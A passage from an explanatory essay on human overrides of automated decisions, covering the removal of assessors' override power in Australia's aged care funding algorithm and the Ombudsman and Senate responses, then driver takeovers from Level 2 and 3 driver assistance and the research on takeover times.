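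This arrangement began on 1 November 2025, along with a new Aged Care Act and a home care programme called Support at Home. By the end of November 2026, a Senate committee and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had recommended changing the law to let people override the algorithm.

### From interview to funding level

The assessor enters answers into a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. It covers mobility, cognition, daily living and the person's wider circumstances, according to The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care*. The software converts the answers into scores, then applies rules that sort people into eight funding levels. The software can also classify someone as ineligible or direct them to a separate programme of entry-level services.

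Level 1 is worth about A$10,700 a year and level 8 about A$78,100, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A result one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe a calculation with three layers:

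- what the person is able to do
- how far existing help already meets their needs
- "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

In October 2025, an official noted in an email that the Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two layers but not the regression equations behind the third. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Without the weights, an outsider can't work out how much memory loss, for example, adds to the total.

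A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives. The assessor must say whether the person needs services urgently, for example because a carer can no longer cope. This judgement has some influence, but it is only one of several factors in the calculation, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026).

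Finally, a second person, the assessment delegate, checks the file and formally approves the level. Legally, the delegate makes the decision, but they must follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, which leave no choice about the level.

AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, insists the system involves no artificial intelligence. That is fair if he means that people wrote the rules and the software only applies them, but the distinction makes little difference to someone who wants a result changed.

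### How assessors lost the override

Early plans left open whether a human would make the final decision. In 2023, the department tested the questionnaire in 22,002 assessments and hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. According to Taylor Fry's report, which is among the released papers, further testing was supposed to inform how much final responsibility for funding a human decision-maker would keep.

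Taylor Fry assessed the data mainly for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. Its remit did not cover whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. It also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 percent of participants completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

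In the weeks before the launch, officials emailed each other about when assessors could override the algorithm, but the department has blacked out most of the discussion. On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department issued a new edition of the assessors' manual and prepared talking points for phone calls to the organisations that employ assessors. According to the talking points, overrides were "now limited" to recommending residential care or short-term programmes, such as rehabilitation or end-of-life care. Assessors recommending ongoing help at home had to accept the level the algorithm assigned.

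The department called this a clarification. But officials prepared to answer a question based on the premise that the department was removing assessors' ability to use clinical judgement. Assessors had evidently expected more freedom, or officials thought they had.

The department gave a legal reason. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow anyone to approve a different level. So the department seems to have worked out very late what its own rules meant, rather than weighed the merits of overrides that week. A petition on Change.org, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says other released emails show that the department warned the minister about this three days before the launch.

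The override button stayed in the software because assessors still need it for the permitted uses. When they press it, the system prompts them for a reason. The department planned to monitor how assessors used the button and to raise improper overrides with their employers as part of managing the employers' contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. By June 2026, the department's manual described changing the level as "unlawful".

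Unlike a placebo control, the button works, but the assessor lacks the authority to use it for the purpose that matters most. In the Polish job centres, by contrast, advisers had the authority but their managers discouraged them from using it.

Aged Care Guide reported that the algorithm had not been trialled before the rollout and that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. This emerged when officials were questioned at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators examine government spending. The department points to the 22,000 assessments of 2023 and to more than 200,000 from 2024–25 that it used to refine the algorithm. Both accounts may be true. Adjusting a formula to fit past assessments is useful, but it does not show what happens when the formula sets people's funding and nobody is allowed to correct it.

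### The other routes to a different result

The table compares the existing ways to change a result, the route that the government plans, and the override that the Ombudsman recommends.

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the answers | Delegate, once per assessment | Assessor edits the answers and the rules recalculate | The answers, and the level that follows from them |
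| Formal review | Older person or their registered supporter, within 28 days | Department | Mistakes in the assessment, but apparently not the rules |
| Exceptional-circumstances route, expected in January 2027 | Delegate, under the July 2026 proposal | Head of the department | The result itself, in a small number of complex cases |
| Recommended override | Delegate | Delegate | The result itself, if it is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests |

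A delegate who finds an error only after the decision can also request a correction within 42 days.

Few people have requested a formal review. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), from 2 July, Rae said that half a percent of the 260,000 assessments between September and March had led to a request for review. That is about 1,300 requests. Some of these assessments took place under the old rules, because the period starts two months before the new ones did. The low rate is also weak evidence that people are satisfied, because someone who is frail, or who does not know how the algorithm reached its result, may not send a written request within four weeks.

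Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

In the 224 cases that ended in a ruling on the decision itself, 59 percent of the decisions were not upheld, which shows that errors got past both the assessor and the delegate. This rate cannot be applied to all levels, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and see it through. The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some people may have obtained a new assessment and others may have given up.

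Formal review suits cases where the assessor got something wrong. Rae said the planned route was for cases where the answers are right but the tool "doesn't neatly capture the needs of the person". The delegate would confirm that the answers were correct, conclude that the rules still produced the wrong result for this person, and pass the case to the department's Secretary, its most senior official, who could use discretion. The delegate could refer a case for an override but not make the override, and the family could not refer a case themselves.

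The extra step will take time, which matters to someone whose illness is progressing quickly. Rae accepted that some people would wait longer, but he expected the step to be quick because few cases would need it. The existing review takes 90 days. His interviewer, Melissa Clarke, pointed out that he could hardly know how many cases there would be before deciding what would trigger the step. He replied that the department could estimate the number from past assessments. For people who already had a result they disputed, he suggested a new assessment. But it would use the same rules, so it would help only if the person's condition had changed or the first answers were wrong.

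### Why editing the answers is not an override

An override replaces the level that the rules produced and leaves the answers unchanged. An edit changes the answers, but the rules still determine the level from them.

Suppose an assessor records that Mrs Hall prepares meals without help, when her daughter helps her. The delegate sends the questionnaire back, the assessor changes the answer to "with some help", and the level may go up. This is a good use of the control, because the original answer was wrong. The manual has a very similar example.

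But suppose Mrs Hall's answers are all correct and put her at level 3, while the delegate thinks her combination of illnesses calls for level 5. The assessor could then get her level 5 only by recording that she cannot do things she can do.

The manual permits this kind of edit only for factual errors, such as contradictions, missing details or answers that do not match the evidence. Some of the corrections it gives as examples would make a person appear to need less help. In one, the assessor had recorded a completely unmet need for help with getting to distant places, although the person could drive. The new level may therefore be higher or lower than the old one, and the delegate must use it either way. A delegate can return the questionnaire only once, so it cannot be edited repeatedly until a better level appears.

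The one exception is for people who already receive home support. If the new result is lower than their present level, the assessor must recommend a level equivalent to the present one, by hand if necessary. The system can therefore accept a level that differs from the algorithm's, but the law doesn't let assessors choose one based on clinical judgement.

An assessor who feels strongly about a case might be tempted to shade the answers anyway. The cost of that would go beyond one person's funding:

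- Care providers use the resulting plan to organise someone's care, so false answers could lead to the wrong help.
- People with a compliant assessor would get more money than people with a strict one, which is the inconsistency that the algorithm was meant to remove.
- If the department refines the algorithm with these assessments, as it has with earlier ones, the false answers would affect other people's levels too.

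If an assessor changed an answer because they disagreed with the level, the records would show it as a factual correction. The delegate and assessor must each write notes explaining an edit, but according to the manual, these notes will not be available once the assessment is final. There is no public evidence of whether or how often assessors change answers for this reason.

It would be more honest to ask assessors for their judgement directly. Kawaguchi's vending algorithm took into account workers' own sales forecasts, which everyone knew were opinions. The questionnaire could similarly include a question about which level the assessor recommends, and the algorithm could give the answer some weight. The question about urgency already does something like this for the priority category. Assessors would still be steering the algorithm, and the rules could still outweigh their recommendation,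 but they would not have to misstate whether Mrs Hall can cook to influence the result.

### The case for a fixed rule

The government's main argument is consistency. If assessors could change the level, two people with the same needs might get different amounts of money depending on who assessed them. A confident family might also talk an assessor into a higher level, while a person living alone might not try. Rae says the rules have to be the same for everyone, and the department adds that funding is limited.

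That argument deserves weight, because money spent on one person is not available for the next. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help already approved for them, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Sympathetic overrides would probably raise levels more often than lower them, leaving less money for people still in the queue.

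Assessors might not use an override well. Most bail judges did worse than a simple points system when they departed from it. But that result depended on knowing which released defendants misbehaved, and there is no similar comparison between aged care assessors and their algorithm. Assessors also spend far longer with each person than the judges did, so the bail result may not apply to them.

The rule also provides less consistency than it might seem to. The same answers always lead to the same level, but two assessors may not record the same answers. If one notes that a man can dress without help and the other notes that he needs some, the algorithm may give him different levels. The questionnaire includes 11 clinical tests. According to the article in Hindustan Times, each test has its own error rate, and the errors compound when a formula combines the results.

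Applying the same rule to everyone can also repeat the same mistake. According to the same article, developers would ideally build such a tool by assessing many people, recording what care each turned out to need, and checking whether that care led to good results. There is no public evidence that the government did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. If the algorithm was built this way, it is largely a summary of expert judgement about typical cases, which makes it odd to rule out expert judgement about unusual ones. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the assessment tool, said she felt "fury" at how the government had used it.

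Rae also credits the uniform rules with shorter waits for an assessment, down from about ten months at worst to a median of less than one. The figures do not clearly show this, because the average wait outside hospitals had already fallen to 53.5 days in October 2025, the month before the launch, according to the national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Either most of the improvement came before the new rules, or the figures measure different things. Fast assessments also don't require a ban on overrides, since the algorithm could calculate every level in seconds and still let a delegate change a few of them.

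One advantage of fixed rules is that a single amendment can help everyone in the same position. In June 2026, the government changed the Aged Care Rules to give people with motor neurone disease urgent priority. The health minister, Butler, explained in *Priority aged care support for Australians with MND* that the disease is rare and fatal and quickly destroys physical function. The amendment covers even patients whose assessors would never have considered an override, and families don't have to argue their case. But it doesn't help people with equally fast diseases that the rules don't name.

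Overrides might have exposed the problem earlier. If assessors across the country had kept moving patients with motor neurone disease up the queue and giving the same reason, the department would have had a list of cases that the rules handled badly. The department did plan to monitor use of the override button, but its aim was to find assessors who broke the guidance.

### What the Ombudsman found

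The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. It is 104 pages long, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, and makes ten recommendations. Anderson concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them. That fits the late emails about whether assessors could override the algorithm.

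EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the findings. The department had not followed two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the welfare debt scheme. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. On the dispute over testing, Anderson found that the trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

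He said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both had a point, because rules and weighted sums are simple enough for an expert to check by hand, unlike many machine learning models, but only if the expert can see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. A drawback of publication is that it shows assessors which answers would raise a person's level, but without it, families cannot tell whether to dispute an answer or a rule.

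The report also criticised the department for not ensuring that assessment organisations met the quality checks in their contracts, or that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The department made too little use of complaints to find faults, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). These failings weaken the case for the algorithm, because its results can only be as good as the answers it receives, and also the case for letting assessors override it, because unqualified assessors are poorly placed to correct it.

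Anderson described individual complaints, including one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Such a case shows that the system can produce a result that looks indefensible, but Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or estimate how often they were wrong. His report is therefore strong evidence about how the department ran the system and what the law allows, but not about the algorithm's accuracy.

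His main recommendation was a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its narrower escalation route. Anderson doubted that this route, as announced in July, would be enough.

### Responsibility without power

Rae has stressed in interviews that a person carries out every assessment and a second person signs off on the result. This is true, but a listener could easily conclude that one of them chooses the level, when the algorithm does. Under European data protection rules, a sign-off that cannot change the result would probably count as a formality.

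Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, assessors are responsible for the answers, and delegates are responsible for noticing when the answers are incomplete or contradictory. If good answers lead to a bad level, neither is responsible, because neither could have changed the level. The people who wrote the rules and those who decided that nobody could depart from them are responsible instead.

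The older person has met only the assessor, who may have spent hours in their living room. The assessor may then have to explain a number they did not choose and perhaps disagree with. This is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

Having no choice may also make delegates less careful in the rest of their job. In the drone experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt detached from the outcome. If delegates come to feel the same way, they may see the whole file as something the algorithm decides and check the answers less closely, although the answers are the one part they can still correct. A clinician's daily work is very different from a drone crash in an experiment, and professional pride may well prevent this. The department could test for the risk, for example by comparing how many planted errors delegates catch when they can change the level and when they cannot.

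### What older people want from a human

Experiments on overrides mostly record what operators do and feel. They provide little evidence of how the decision looks to the person it affects, who usually sees a single result and cannot know how accurate the algorithm is in general.

The Change.org petitioner's partner has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. Under the old system, the partner was on level 3 of 4. After a reassessment, the algorithm chose level 3 of 8, which the petitioner describes as a fraction of the support. The petitioner objects both to the amount and to how it was decided, complaining that "no clinician made that call". A higher level from the same algorithm would resolve only the complaint about the amount. If a clinician confirmed the low level and explained why, that might resolve the complaint about the process, but the couple would still be unable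 to pay for physiotherapy.

If the delegate could override the algorithm, the older person would not have to do anything to get a wrong result corrected, and might never learn of the error. Formal review requires them to know that they can ask for it, meet the deadline, and argue against a score whose reasoning they often have not seen. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with such disputes, has reported a 50 percent rise in requests for information and advocacy. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) treats human oversight, transparency and review as essential protections. Accessible review does not replace human oversight, because it reaches only people who complain.

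Older people might also regret letting assessors override the algorithm freely, since an assessor who can raise a person's level can also lower it. Parliament could allow only increases, or require a second opinion for reductions. Either rule would protect the person being assessed, but on a fixed budget it would lengthen the wait for others.

### Attempts to restore the override

The dispute reached parliament in February 2026, when the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties later signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced a bill in the Senate whose title refers to restoring "human override" in aged care assessments.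 Rae announced the escalation route in July, when the Senate was about to vote on the bill.

According to the petition, the Senate has since passed the bill and the government is blocking it. To become law it would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

In November 2026, a Senate committee on Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change to the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessment. This would be faster than sending cases to the head of the department. Senators argued that the funding and priority algorithms often underestimate what people need. Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the committee was also concerned that the priority mechanism was too inflexible for people with complex needs. It is plausible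 that the algorithms often underestimate need, but the Ombudsman did not measure this, and the formal reviews cover too few people to settle it.

The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could ask assessors to write down the level they would choose before seeing the algorithm's. This would not require changing anyone's funding during the study. The differences would show how often assessors disagree with the algorithm, in which direction, and for which illnesses. If the reviewers also tracked what care people later needed, they could find out whether the assessors' choices or the algorithm's were right more often.

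## Drivers who must take over from driver assistance

Unlike an aged care delegate, who can study a wrong result but has no power to change it, a driver can override driver assistance by tapping the brake. However, the driver may have only a second or two to notice a problem and react.

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, but drivers must still watch the traffic. At Level 3, the car monitors the road itself and signals the driver to take over when necessary. A Level 2 driver may get no such signal, so the driver must decide when to intervene.

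### What each control switches off

Tesla's *Autosteer*, a page of the online Model Y manual, describes a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the car ahead. An optional feature called Navigate on Autosteer also changes lanes and takes motorway exits. Drivers can intervene in several ways:

| What the driver does | Automatic steering | Speed control |
|---|---|---|
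| Presses the brake | Ends | Ends |
| Presses the scroll button on the wheel | Ends | Ends |
| Takes over the steering | Ends | Ends |
| Presses the accelerator | Continues | Car speeds up, then returns to the set speed |
| Signals a lane change | Continues, and changes lane if it can | Continues |
| Touches the Navigate on Autosteer button to cancel it | Continues, without following the route | Continues |

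The accelerator overrides the car's speed only while the driver presses it. When the car cannot detect the speed limit, Autosteer caps the car's speed. If the driver accelerates past that cap, the car will not brake automatically for obstacles until the driver releases the pedal.

These effects can change between versions of the same car. According to an older Tesla manual, taking the wheel ended steering assistance but left cruise control on. An owner who had driven a 2021 Model Y for 59,000 miles described the difference in NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), a report to the US road safety regulator. Four days after getting a 2026 model, the owner swerved to avoid another car. Cruise control ended along with steering assistance, the car slowed abruptly, and the owner accelerated hard to avoid being hit from behind. This account is unverified, but the change it describes matches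 the two manuals.

Other makes assign different effects to the same controls. Signalling starts a lane change in the Tesla, but it suspended steering assistance in a Polestar 2, according to Polestar's *Temporary disabling of steering assistance with Pilot Assist*, part of a 2021 manual. According to Polestar's *Standby mode for Pilot Assist*, braking ends all assistance, but driving above the set speed does so only after a minute. Volvo's *Enabling and disabling steering assistance when driving* describes a button that turns off steering assistance but leaves the speed control on. A driver who rents an unfamiliar car could therefore use a familiar control and get an unexpected result.

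### Losing track of who is steering

A Tesla driver can believe the car is steering when it is not. A blue steering wheel icon on the touchscreen means Autosteer is steering, and a grey one means it is available but inactive. If the driver's foot brushes the brake on a straight road, Autosteer turns off, a chime sounds and the icon turns grey. The car keeps going roughly straight for a moment, so a driver who misses both signals may not notice the change until the next bend.

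Drivers can easily take over by accident. Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, and one said that most of his takeovers were accidental. He tapped the brake before corners out of habit. He also had to keep some pressure on the wheel to prove that he was there, and he took control if he flinched and gripped it. According to Tesla's manual, drivers must turn the wheel with enough force for the car to detect their hands, but not enough to take over.

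Drivers can also make the opposite mistake. They may touch the Navigate on Autosteer button and think they have switched everything off, when the car has only stopped following the route and is still steering. The car also makes this change automatically when it leaves a motorway. A chime sounds for this partial change too, so drivers who haven't learned to tell the chimes apart must look at the screen. It shows one blue line in the lane when Navigate on Autosteer is active and two when only Autosteer is. Autosteer also stays on when the car stops in traffic and can accelerate again when the traffic moves.

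Some systems change mode without any action by the driver. Polestar's *Pilot Assist* explains that the steering assistance may switch off where lane markings are worn and switch back on when the markings improve. The car prompts the driver to take more control, and an unlit steering wheel symbol shows that the assistance is off. In Volvo's cars, the steering wheel vibrates, which a driver can notice without looking away from the road.

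Hands-free driving makes confusion more dangerous. According to Chevrolet's *How to use Super Cruise*, some recent models have both a hands-free mode and a hands-on mode, and each shows a green icon when active. Only the hands-free mode also turns on a green light bar on the steering wheel, so a driver who relies on the icon's colour might let go of the wheel in hands-on mode. The car can also fail to detect that the driver is steering, in which case Chevrolet advises gripping the front and back of the wheel firmly in two places and turning it slightly.

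### How drivers explain the car's behaviour

Perry and Ammari interviewed drivers to learn how they make sense of a system they cannot inspect. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes, and all participants had owned their cars for at least six months. Thirteen participants were men. Twelve drove Teslas, mostly with a test version of the Full Self-Driving software, so some of the faults they described may no longer exist.

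The drivers had developed folk theories, informal explanations based on experience. Many described the car as if it had human senses and limits. One thought it stopped in busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another thought it needed a steady supply of things to detect and stopped working on empty roads in Montana because there were too few. A third noticed that his car swerved around a deer but drove through potholes and large boxes. A fourth concluded that the car avoided only objects that looked like cones.

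A folk theory can be wrong about the cause and still help a driver decide when to intervene. Someone who expects the assistance to fail on empty roads will be ready to take over there, whether the real reason is a lack of input or faded lane markings. But the same theory could make the driver too relaxed on a busy road with equally faded markings.

Drivers found sudden braking for no visible reason the hardest behaviour to explain. They suggested that optical illusions or the shadows of bridges caused it, but these guesses did not help them predict when it would happen again. One driver did not trust the system in snow because hard braking could make the car skid.

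Drivers usually took over in places where they had learned not to trust the car. One intervened at complicated junctions when the car seemed to choose the wrong road. Another grabbed the wheel at a construction site where the painted line ran under a concrete barrier. A third stepped in when leaving a highway because the car slowed too little for the lower speed limit. One man took over for comfort, on curved ramps where the car's gentlest driving mode made him seasick.

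Not knowing why the car behaved as it did affected drivers' trust in different ways. One driver believed that the system handed back control only when it lacked the right information, and found these handovers predictable. Another found it exhausting to keep his hands ready to grab the wheel at any moment, yet joked that on a familiar motorway one could sing, dance and eat dinner, as long as one held the wheel and looked ahead. Drivers sensibly tended to trust the system on particular roads, but long stretches without trouble could also lead to the learned carelessness that reliable automation encourages.

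### What drivers think they teach the car

A driver who takes over overrides what the car is doing at that moment. Whether the takeover also steers the system's later behaviour depends on how the manufacturer uses the data, which drivers cannot see. Most participants had never tried to give structured feedback on a failure.

One man's car jerked whenever it reached the gravel road to his house, and he repeatedly pressed a button that sent a recording to the manufacturer's engineers. After a software update, the car handled the road better. He guessed that his recordings had helped, but he had no way of knowing, because the engineers might have fixed the problem for everyone with other data. Drivers may therefore be unable to tell a working feedback button from a placebo control.

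Drivers could influence the car more directly through settings, such as how assertively it changes lanes, but they had to learn what the settings did by trial and error. One woman kept the shortest following distance because other drivers cut into any larger gap. She became uneasy after reading that Tesla had blamed a crash on a driver's use of that setting. She understood what the setting did on her own roads but did not know how much risk it added.

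Perry and Ammari propose that drivers should be able to describe failures, see what triggered sudden braking, and learn whether others have had the same problem. This seems useful, though drivers are less isolated than the study suggests. The woman with the short following distance had read about other people's crashes, and the researchers recruited some participants through social media. Still, a manufacturer could connect hundreds of complaints about one bridge far more reliably than drivers on a discussion forum could.

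### How researchers measure a takeover

Researchers use driving simulators to measure how fast people react, which interviews cannot do. In a Delft experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory task while the simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. After 30 to 60 seconds, when the car was seven seconds from a collision scene, it prompted them to take over. Each participant did this nine times. The car had Level 3 automation, which allows drivers to do other things until they are prompted to take over.

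Researchers can time several steps after such a request:

- how long the driver takes to look away from the other task
- when the driver's eyes reach the road
- when the driver's hands reach the wheel
- when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button to take control, which is the usual definition of takeover time.

Drivers can react quickly but badly, so researchers also measure how well they carry out the manoeuvre, for example by how hard they brake and how close the car comes to an obstacle. To measure attention before the takeover, researchers track drivers' eyes or test how a distracting task affects them. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) recorded eye movements and brain activity from 37 participants, who had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over by pressing a red button on the wheel. Pressing a button is simpler than steering around an obstacle, so these times are not directly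 comparable with times to brake or steer.

### What affects takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

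The researchers also compared conditions within the same studies, which is better evidence of cause and effect:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Getting a request to take over instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
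| Sound instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

The result for sound comes from only a few studies. Early warnings are not necessarily bad, even though drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over when they had 3 seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. The drivers with more time still had almost 4 seconds left, compared with less than 2 for the others, so part of their delay may have been a choice.

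Average takeover times also hide the drivers most likely to crash, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. If takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 100 would need more than 7 seconds. In a country with millions of drivers, a warning that gives the average driver plenty of time could still come too late for many people.

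Newer experiments vary the warning. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), drivers approaching roadworks got 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' notice from a beep, either alone or with a large text banner on the car's central display. The meta-analysis gives little reason to expect the banner to make drivers take over sooner, since visual warnings had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other conditions. The banner might still help drivers understand what the beep meant.

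These results apply only partly to Level 2. Only 62 of the 520 conditions involved it, and the meta-analysis left out studies that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, as Tesla does. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators. It cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

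### Takeovers on real roads

The best recent evidence on Level 2 comes from ordinary driving. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. They removed turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

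In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance switched off. The typical gap was 0.08 seconds, which mostly reflects the car's delay in responding to the driver. The moment when automation ends is therefore a poor starting point for measuring a driver's reaction.

The danger often increased briefly after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured this with time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

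A little mathematics explains the delay. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, time to collision is s/c and changes at a rate of

−1 + sb/c².

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, time to collision rises only when the driver's deceleration is greater than the closing speed squared divided by the gap. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, time to collision is 3 seconds, and the driver must slow by more than 3.3 metres per second every second to increase it. Touching the brake switches the assistance off immediately, but the danger passes only once the driver has braked hard enough for long enough.

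Drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already deteriorating, and nobody knows what the car would have done if they had waited, so these figures do not show that taking over made things worse. Wang and Zhou came closer to an answer by modelling how drivers brake after a takeover and comparing this with the car's behaviour before one. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted for a human. This fits the interviewee who took over because his car did not slow enough. But the comparison only slightly improved predictions of when takeovers would happen, so drivers must also respond to much else.

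The study also cannot measure how often drivers should have taken over but did not, because a recording exists only if the assistance switched off. Drivers who were watching the road and intervened in time are therefore easier to study than drivers who were looking at their phones when the car happened to handle the situation without them.

### Steering together

With shared steering, the driver and the car both apply force to the steering wheel, and the driver can correct the car's path without switching the assistance off. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, noted that the Polestar 2 continued to assist while the driver steered around an obstacle. This resembles Herrmann's idea of a temporary intervention.

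With shared steering, an accidental flinch would matter less because the car would keep helping afterwards. Shared steering would also suit small corrections, such as moving away from a lorry. But it makes it harder to tell whether the driver or the car is steering. If the car pushes towards the centre of the lane while the driver tries to avoid a box, the driver must overcome that push and may not know whether the car has detected the box. Buick's *Super Cruise* addresses part of this problem with a pulsing blue light, which means the system is active but has detected manual steering.

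Experiments could compare the two designs by having drivers make the same small correction and the same emergency swerve with each. A design that works well for the correction might be worse for the swerve.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then spends most of the time monitoring, which is tiring, and gets less practice at doing the job by hand. When the machine fails, the operator has to perform a difficult task with skills that may have faded. Automation therefore increases the need for operator training. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost skill or no longer clearly understand what is happening.

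The interviews support the claim that automation leaves the hard parts of a task to people. Drivers said the assistance worked poorly around roadworks, in bad weather and at unusual junctions. One said it handed back control at a sharp bend on a country road, where an inattentive driver might go off a cliff.

Drivers take over often at Level 2. The recordings Wang and Zhou collected include more than six takeovers per drive, many for ordinary reasons. People also drive on some roads without the assistance, so they get plenty of practice at ordinary driving and at switching the system off. Like drivers who have no assistance, they get little practice at the sudden emergencies that matter most.

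The evidence on attention is stronger than the evidence on lost skill. Drivers who had been using a handheld device took over more than a second later, and a few studies found a similar delay in drivers whose eyes had been closed. The improvement at the second takeover suggests that practice helps, but people may only have learned to expect a request. The improvement is also little evidence of whether months of automated driving weaken someone's ability to swerve. To find that out, researchers would have to test the same drivers before and after they started using the assistance, and compare them with people who kept driving without it.

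The same improvement also makes the results of many experiments look too favourable. Someone who takes over nine times in one session is better prepared than a driver whose car has followed the same motorway without trouble for a year. Training could narrow that difference, but a Tesla owner only has to read a pop-up message and touch "Yes" to turn on Autosteer for the first time. A few practice emergencies in a simulator would probably prepare drivers better, though researchers would need to retest them months later to see whether the benefit lasts.

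## Feed controls on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram

People who press "not interested" under a video have trouble telling whether it worked. If the next fifty videos look better, the cause may be the button or something else they watched that evening. Similarly, drivers who sent recordings of a fault to the car's manufacturer could not tell whether they had improved anything.

People may also fail to find a feed control, see very little change after using it, or see a change that soon wears off. A platform can do well on one of these points and badly on the others.

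### How a feed picks the next video

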